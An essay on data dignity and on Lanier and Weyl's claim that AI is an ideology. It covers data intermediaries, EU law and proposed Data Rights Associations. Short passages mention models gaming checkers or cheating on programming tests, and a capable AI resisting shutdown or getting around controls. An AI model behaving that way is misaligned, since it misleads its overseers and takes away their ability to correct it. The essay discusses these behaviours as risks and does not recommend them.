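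They therefore looked for technical substitutes, one of which would make leaked data less convincing. For example, a coalition may want its member Alice to know that a record is genuine, but not want her to sell it privately. It can give her a cryptographic proof of the statement "Either this record is genuine, or I am Alice." Alice knows that she didn't make the proof, so she can trust the record. A buyer can't rule out that she made it, so the proof doesn't convince him.

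Another substitute is an escrow agent, a neutral party that can see both a buyer's question and a coalition's data. In one example, Charlie asks where to go on a Saturday night in Chicago. He doesn't want anyone to learn how much he likes sugary soda, and the coalition with the best answer allows only uses that promote healthy eating. Neither can judge the exchange without seeing something the other wants to hide, so the agent decides for them. The agent would keep a tamper-proof log that auditors could check.

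These tools suit organizations that already want to cooperate. Henderson and Prewitt point to hospitals, which together hold billions of mammograms but have had no safe way to pool them. The largest available collections contain only 3 to 5 million images. The tools do less against a platform like Google, which records its users' searches itself and doesn't need them to prove what they searched for.

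### Europe and the US Senate

The European Union has gone further than most governments in recognizing data intermediaries. Its Data Governance Act, which began to apply in September 2023, covers services that help people share data or negotiate over its use. Henderson and Prewitt's complaint that the act treats intermediaries as "marketplaces, not fiduciaries" is only partly right, because, as Duncan points out, the act requires intermediaries to act in the best interest of the people whose data they handle. But he also notes that European law doesn't let people delegate their data rights, and being able to do so was one of Prewitt's conditions. Nor does the act oblige any platform to bargain, so an intermediary can still have very little power to help its members.

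In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into another law, the Data Act. The draft text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) provides for "voluntary registration of data intermediation services," while the existing act requires providers to notify a public authority before they start. The existing rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a replacement. The change would reduce paperwork for intermediaries but wouldn't require platforms to negotiate with them.

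RadicalxChange says that the principles of the Data Freedom Act have "greatly influenced" other policies. One of its two examples is the European Data Union Strategy. "Union" here refers to the European Union, as in "Banking Union," and the strategy has nothing to do with unions of people who supply data. Its main aims are to make more data available for AI and to simplify the rules on data. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* lists the foundation's feedback on the strategy, but that doesn't show that the Commission adopted any of its ideas.

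The other example is a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would let people sue AI companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. The senators share the foundation's view that companies take too much for free, but their bill gives people an individual right based on individual consent, the approach the foundation's 2021 letter rejected. RadicalxChange links to the senators' announcement but offers no evidence that they drew on the Data Freedom Act.

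On a smaller scale, the foundation has also proposed a tool that would let news organizations, or bodies representing the whole industry, control which AI companies may train on their material. The news industry is an easier place to start because publishers are few and already hold rights to their archives.

### Data Rights Associations

*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a brief published in August 2026, is the most detailed successor to the Data Freedom Act. It proposes that Congress or the states create Data Rights Associations. Viljoen is one of its four authors. The publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, is a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, and the brief's examples reflect that focus. Parents might bargain over the notifications an app sends their children, and a religious group might refuse to let a company train AI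 companions on its members' conversations. Writers could still bargain for payment, but an association would also represent its members' interests in privacy and in control over how companies use data.

The associations would be nonprofits, certified by a regulator and controlled by their members. They would owe members duties of care, loyalty and disclosure, and members could sue an association that breached those duties. A person could belong to several associations, though generally only one could set the terms for any given product.

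An association could demand negotiations once it had 25,000 members who used a company's product, or members whose data brought the company an estimated $1 million a year. It could also qualify by showing serious and lasting harm to a community it represented. The company would then have to bargain in good faith, as American employers must with a certified union. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer to a neutral panel, which would choose one.

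This kind of arbitration discourages extreme demands. Suppose an association asks for $10 per member, the company offers $2, and the panel thinks $5 is fair. The panel would pick $2 because it is closer to $5. The association would have won if it had asked for $7.

Arbitration also changes where an association's power comes from. Google would hardly notice if 25,000 people withheld their data, but it would have to take a panel seriously if the panel could impose their terms. But the panel would need some idea of what is fair. Data attribution can't yet price data reliably, and no expert calculation can settle whether a chatbot should be allowed to help with homework.

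The low threshold could also lead to many negotiations. A platform with 250 million American users could in principle face 10,000 associations of the minimum size. Cochrane and colleagues would therefore let a company ask to bargain with a few groups of associations at once. If a regulator had to put all the associations into a single group, a deal would need support from a majority of the associations, or from associations representing 75 percent of the members. Two thirds of the small associations could block a deal, as could two thirds of the medium or large ones.

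The brief has a good answer to the problem of Carla, who undercut Ana and Ben by selling on her own. If an association won a general privacy rule, such as a ban on selling location records to data brokers, the company would have to apply it by default to similar users who hadn't joined. Carla could opt out, but the company couldn't pay her to do so. Payments for data could still go only to members, which would give people a reason to join.

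It is less clear that enough people would take part in running the associations. Facebook let users vote on its data policies from 2009 to 2012, then dropped the scheme because few voted. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, which only let users accept or reject Facebook's proposals. Duncan is more skeptical about direct votes in general, and questions whether people outside a few niche communities would keep up with frequent referendums on data. Members would have less to do if they only chose an association and left the bargaining to its officers, but the officers could then ignore them more easily.

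Associations could also sue one another. If one gave a company permission to use data in a way that unreasonably harmed another's members, the second could seek damages or an order to stop it. Cochrane and colleagues expect this threat to push associations to negotiate together. The rule could also lead to many lawsuits, because almost any permission to use data reveals something about people outside the association that gave it, and judges or arbitrators would have to decide how much of that is unreasonable.

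## The 2020 essay: AI as an ideology

In March 2020 Lanier and Weyl published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* in WIRED. The essay opens with a worry then common among technologists and foreign policy experts, that China was ahead in AI. On this view, AI needed more and more data, and China could collect it without the limits that liberal democracies impose. Whichever power first achieved superhuman intelligence would probably dominate, so the West had to sacrifice privacy to compete. China's supposed advantage has not been decisive so far, since the strongest models in December 2026 are still American.

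Accepting this account means thinking of AI as a thing that a country can have, with people's data as its fuel. Lanier and Weyl thought that was the mistake. In their view, the term "AI" makes software seem independent of people when it depends on them, which lets a few claim rewards that many others helped to produce. Lanier had made the argument in 2014, and Weyl went on to develop it with others. In a 2021 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, posted as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl cited the WIRED essay for his views on AI and announced a paper with the researcher Divya Siddarth.

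### From hidden translators to "There Is No A.I."

Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk published on the website Edge, returns to his example of translation programs. Slang and current events change daily, so the programs of that time needed a constant supply of new translations, which companies collected from millions of translators without telling them. The companies gave their services names and personalities, like Siri and Cortana, which made the software look self-sufficient. Lanier rejected the common comparison between workers who lose out to technology and the makers of buggy whips, because cars had no use for whips, while the translation programs still needed translators and were driving down their pay.

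Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion whose priests have people build pyramids for a god. The builders think they are serving the god, but the priests benefit. He complained that this mythology makes people too trusting. If most people choose films from a program's suggestions, for example, their choices can't show whether the suggestions were any good. He did not object to the techniques themselves, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognizing patterns such as faces.

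By 2023 chatbots had made the question much more pressing, and Lanier restated his view in *There Is No A.I.*, an essay in The New Yorker. In a passage reprinted online as *Think of AI as a tool*, he likened OpenAI's GPT-4 to a version of Wikipedia with far more data, "mashed together using statistics." UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarizes a talk he gave at Berkeley that September. He wanted people to see the model as a means of collaboration among those who supplied its data, rather than as a participant that works with its users, which is how people usually picture it. Engineers would explain an output by calculating which people's contributions had influenced it most.

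In an interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Lanier gave the example of a chatbot that starts behaving strangely. The explanation should be that it was imitating, say, a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction. When an output is valuable, the people whose work mattered most to it should be paid. Data attribution can't yet support such payments reliably, so for now this is a research program.

Lanier told UnHerd that his argument was pragmatic, and that neither logic nor evidence could settle whether a machine has inner experience. He argued that if people think of AI as an alien being, they won't know what to regulate or how to define harm. He said this was why he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The interviewer, Florence Read, asked whether he was just comforting himself with words. He answered that his view demanded more of engineers and regulators than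 the "mystical" one, which lets them sit back in awe.

Lanier and Weyl make a claim about the term "AI", a claim about how current software works, and sometimes a forecast about what software can become. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Does "AI" name anything?

The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't name one technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article, she traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues, who needed a label for a varied set of projects. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose moves in Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. Bender thinks the shared name creates the illusion of a single flexible machine, even though engineers built each system for its own purpose.

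She is right about the history, and naming the specific system helps. But this is a point about words. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and oil tankers, but the word's breadth doesn't mean that vehicles don't exist or can't hurt anyone. Her point about separate systems has also become less true, because one language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), the paper that Weyl had announced, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticized a more specific target, "actually existing AI", by which they meant the aims and practices of the leading laboratories. They argued that these laboratories wanted machines that would surpass people and work without them, and that this put capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. Some of the evidence for these aims came from the laboratories themselves, such as OpenAI's mission statement, which refers to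 "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

"Ideology" is a reasonable word for a set of aims like this. But Siddarth and colleagues also wrote that many of the resulting technologies have "genuine utility", so there is a technology as well as an ideology, and the WIRED title wrongly presents them as alternatives.

Their best argument links AI's aims to the concentration of power. A laboratory that measures success by what a machine can do alone has a reason to spend heavily on the machine and involve as few people as possible. They reported that Microsoft had put $1 billion in one year into developing GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They estimated that this was roughly as much investment per employee as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The sums have since grown much larger, as Anthropic's spending commitments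 show.

Their economic evidence is less convincing. They blamed the pursuit of autonomous AI for a slowdown in productivity growth, but that slowdown began in the mid-1970s, long before the laboratories they criticized existed. The slowdown may show, as Lanier and Weyl argued, that companies have put too much effort into replacing workers, but it offers little evidence about language models.

### How much do current systems depend on people?

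*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, is the fullest academic statement of the idea of AI as collaboration. One of its four authors, James Evans, had also worked on *How AI Fails Us*. The article compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly condenses written culture, and also loses a lot of detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants and of the people who graded the model's answers.

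This factual claim is true of today's language models, which learned from human writing and whose developers still pay people to write examples and grade answers. But data dignity is about bargaining power, and a model's past dependence on people gives them very little, since they can't withdraw what it has already learned. The translators of 2014 were in a stronger position, at least in principle, because translation programs would have become outdated without their new work.

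People also still supervise much of what AI does. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This supports Lanier's picture of software as something people do together, though about one change in eight needed no such help. The people steering at Google are also mostly well-paid engineers, so the figure does little to help the case of the strangers whose writing trained the model.

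### Could software stop depending on people?

The best evidence that it could, at least for some work, comes from mathematics and computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some set of yes-or-no choices can meet every condition on a list, where each condition can be met in three ways. With n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Most researchers believed that even the best possible algorithm would need time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

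People had still defined the 3-SAT problem, built the model and written the mathematics it learned from, but none of them had written down the algorithm it produced. Bender quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In this case, nobody knew the algorithm well enough to order it. Lanier told UnHerd that language models contain no ideas and can only mash things up. The 3-SAT result can count as a mash-up of earlier mathematics, but so can most new mathematics by people.

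Lanier also objected that a machine might pass for intelligent because its human judges had lowered their standards. This is a serious problem when people judge a conversation, but it doesn't apply to a proof that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI's separate solution to the 3-SAT question came with such a proof, as Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Computer checking has also changed how models learn. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a math problem and gets two right. A program gives each correct attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0, for an average of 0.25. In one common method, the training procedure then compares each attempt with the average:

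advantage = score − average score

The correct attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The procedure adjusts the model to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, then moves on to another problem. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore be able to succeed occasionally from the start, and for language models that ability comes mainly from human text. People also usually choose the problems, or design the system that generates them, and decide what the checking program will accept. A mistake in these choices can teach the model to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Where no reliable checker exists, developers still need people's judgment.

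In Go, even the human examples turned out to be unnecessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from games between people. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. This shows that dependence on human examples isn't a permanent feature of software, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most human work, so the result doesn't show that software can do without people everywhere.

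Any claim about whether software will become independent more generally is a forecast, and nobody has shown that it can't. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world as people do, since human brains do it. They say much more firmly that enlarging current models won't produce intelligent agents, but that is also a forecast, and their description of the models doesn't prove it.

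Training on checked answers also makes Lanier's version of data dignity harder to carry out. An attribution method might trace the 3-SAT algorithm to earlier papers, but none of them contained it, and some of the model's skill may have come from practice on other problems. Likewise, if a model cheats on a programming test because cheating earned high scores in training, there may be no human-written source, such as a soap opera, to trace the behavior to.

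### Dependence and danger

Even complete dependence on human data would not show that a system lacks abilities. A model that learned about computer security entirely from human experts could still help someone break into a network. People have to test a model to find out what it can do, even if they know where its data came from.

In 2014 Lanier had a different reason for thinking that AI was a distraction. He imagined cheap drones that hunt and kill people, sent out in one version by terrorists or bored teenagers and in the other by an AI. He argued that the drones are the problem either way, so society should control them and not worry about the algorithm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, compared this in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) to saying that humans rule the planet because of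 their "actuators", such as hands, rather than their intelligence.

Lanier was right that controls on drones would help whether teenagers or an AI directed them. But the difference matters too. Police can arrest teenagers, and most teenagers would lose interest eventually, whereas a capable AI could find a way around the controls or use something other than drones.

MIRI's main argument also doesn't rely on the mythology that Lanier criticized. MIRI was concerned that an AI with almost any goal would achieve it better with more resources and without people interfering, so it could be dangerous without hating anyone or being alive. Real systems may or may not behave that way, and calling them collaborations doesn't settle the question.

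By 2023 Lanier took the danger more seriously. He told UnHerd that people could use the new technology to destroy themselves, and that those who feared extinction were not "entirely wrong." But he still thought the danger lay in how people treat software. He compared this to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes. He blamed the way Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it, and thought that chatbots sold as trustworthy companions could lead to similar disasters. This is a good argument for clear instructions and a working off switch, but it is less helpful if a system becomes capable enough to resist being switched off, because the designers would then also have to solve that problem inside the software.

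### Weyl and the rationalists

Weyl's disagreement with people who worry about AI was more political. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he attacked the belief that experts with formal training should make most policy, while the public judges only the results. He saw an extreme form of this belief in the rationalist movement, which grew up around a blog by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also criticized AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

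Weyl argued that any formal description of what is good, written by a small group, will leave out something important that only other people know. If so, nobody can make a powerful AI safe by giving it the right goals. He compared trying to do so to asking how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Most people who believe in democracy would say that there shouldn't be a dictator. Weyl wanted institutions that would prevent any small group of people or AI systems from gaining so much power. He also wanted AI whose goals and failures ordinary people could understand.

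Many alignment researchers share Weyl's premise. Their standard example, which he repeats, is a machine told to make paper clips that turns the world into paper clips because its designers left something out of its goal. His remedy addresses who should control a powerful system, which technical work can't settle. But institutions also need the technical work, because they can't restrain an AI that ignores them.

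Alexander replied in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He argued that formal rules often protect people from biased experts. For example, American colleges in the 1920s replaced admission by test scores with a broader judgment of each applicant, and used this to keep Jewish students out. On Weyl's section about AI, he wrote only that it would be "kinder to everyone involved to just pass over it entirely." He did not answer its comparison with a dictator, which is probably the best part of the essay. Weyl conceded in his reply that he had got some facts and beliefs about the rationalists wrong, but said parts of Alexander's response confirmed his concerns.

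That October Weyl went further in *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (2021), writing that he had treated the rationalists as a stand-in for Silicon Valley, whose unaccountable power was his real concern. He now thought the two overlapped less than he had supposed, and that rationalists could be allies in limiting the race to build more capable AI. He called the piece "more a confession and warning than an apology." He withdrew his hostility and his exaggeration of the group's influence but kept many of his arguments, and said his distaste for most rationalist writing had grown.

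### Where Lanier and Weyl stand now

Lanier repeated his central claim in 2026 on the podcast StarTalk, in an episode called "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)" (transcribed by Pangambam, 2026). In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, the columnist Boran (2026) reports that Lanier again compared language models to Wikipedia, but said that the models' contributors were much less visible and had far less choice. He also noted with amusement that chatbots now write fluent defenses of data dignity, having been trained on so much writing about it.

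Press accounts have often been sympathetic. In 2014 Gizmodo relayed Lanier's argument in *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*. Boran finds Lanier's ideas more prescient as they age, and repeats his claim that problems like security and hallucination (a chatbot's habit of making things up) become manageable once engineers look at the people behind the data. That may be true of an error copied from a bad source, but a model can also combine accurate sources into a false statement.

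Weyl has changed his vocabulary more than his position. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, governments and, more recently, corporations. He counted these as superintelligence because they can do things no individual can. He still thought that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous and less useful, since they lose the feedback that would correct them. When asked whether East or West would win the AI race, he compared it to a race toward a wall, in which the winner is whoever swerves.

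The Berkman Klein Center, which hosted the talk, said in its summary that his approach offered a way past both the fear of superintelligence and AI's "disappointing real-world performance." The word "disappointing" now looks dated for mathematics and programming. The comparison with institutions is more useful, because people have long experience of limiting the power of governments and companies. But those institutions have always needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom can refuse. An AI system that needed fewer people would remove some of that protection.
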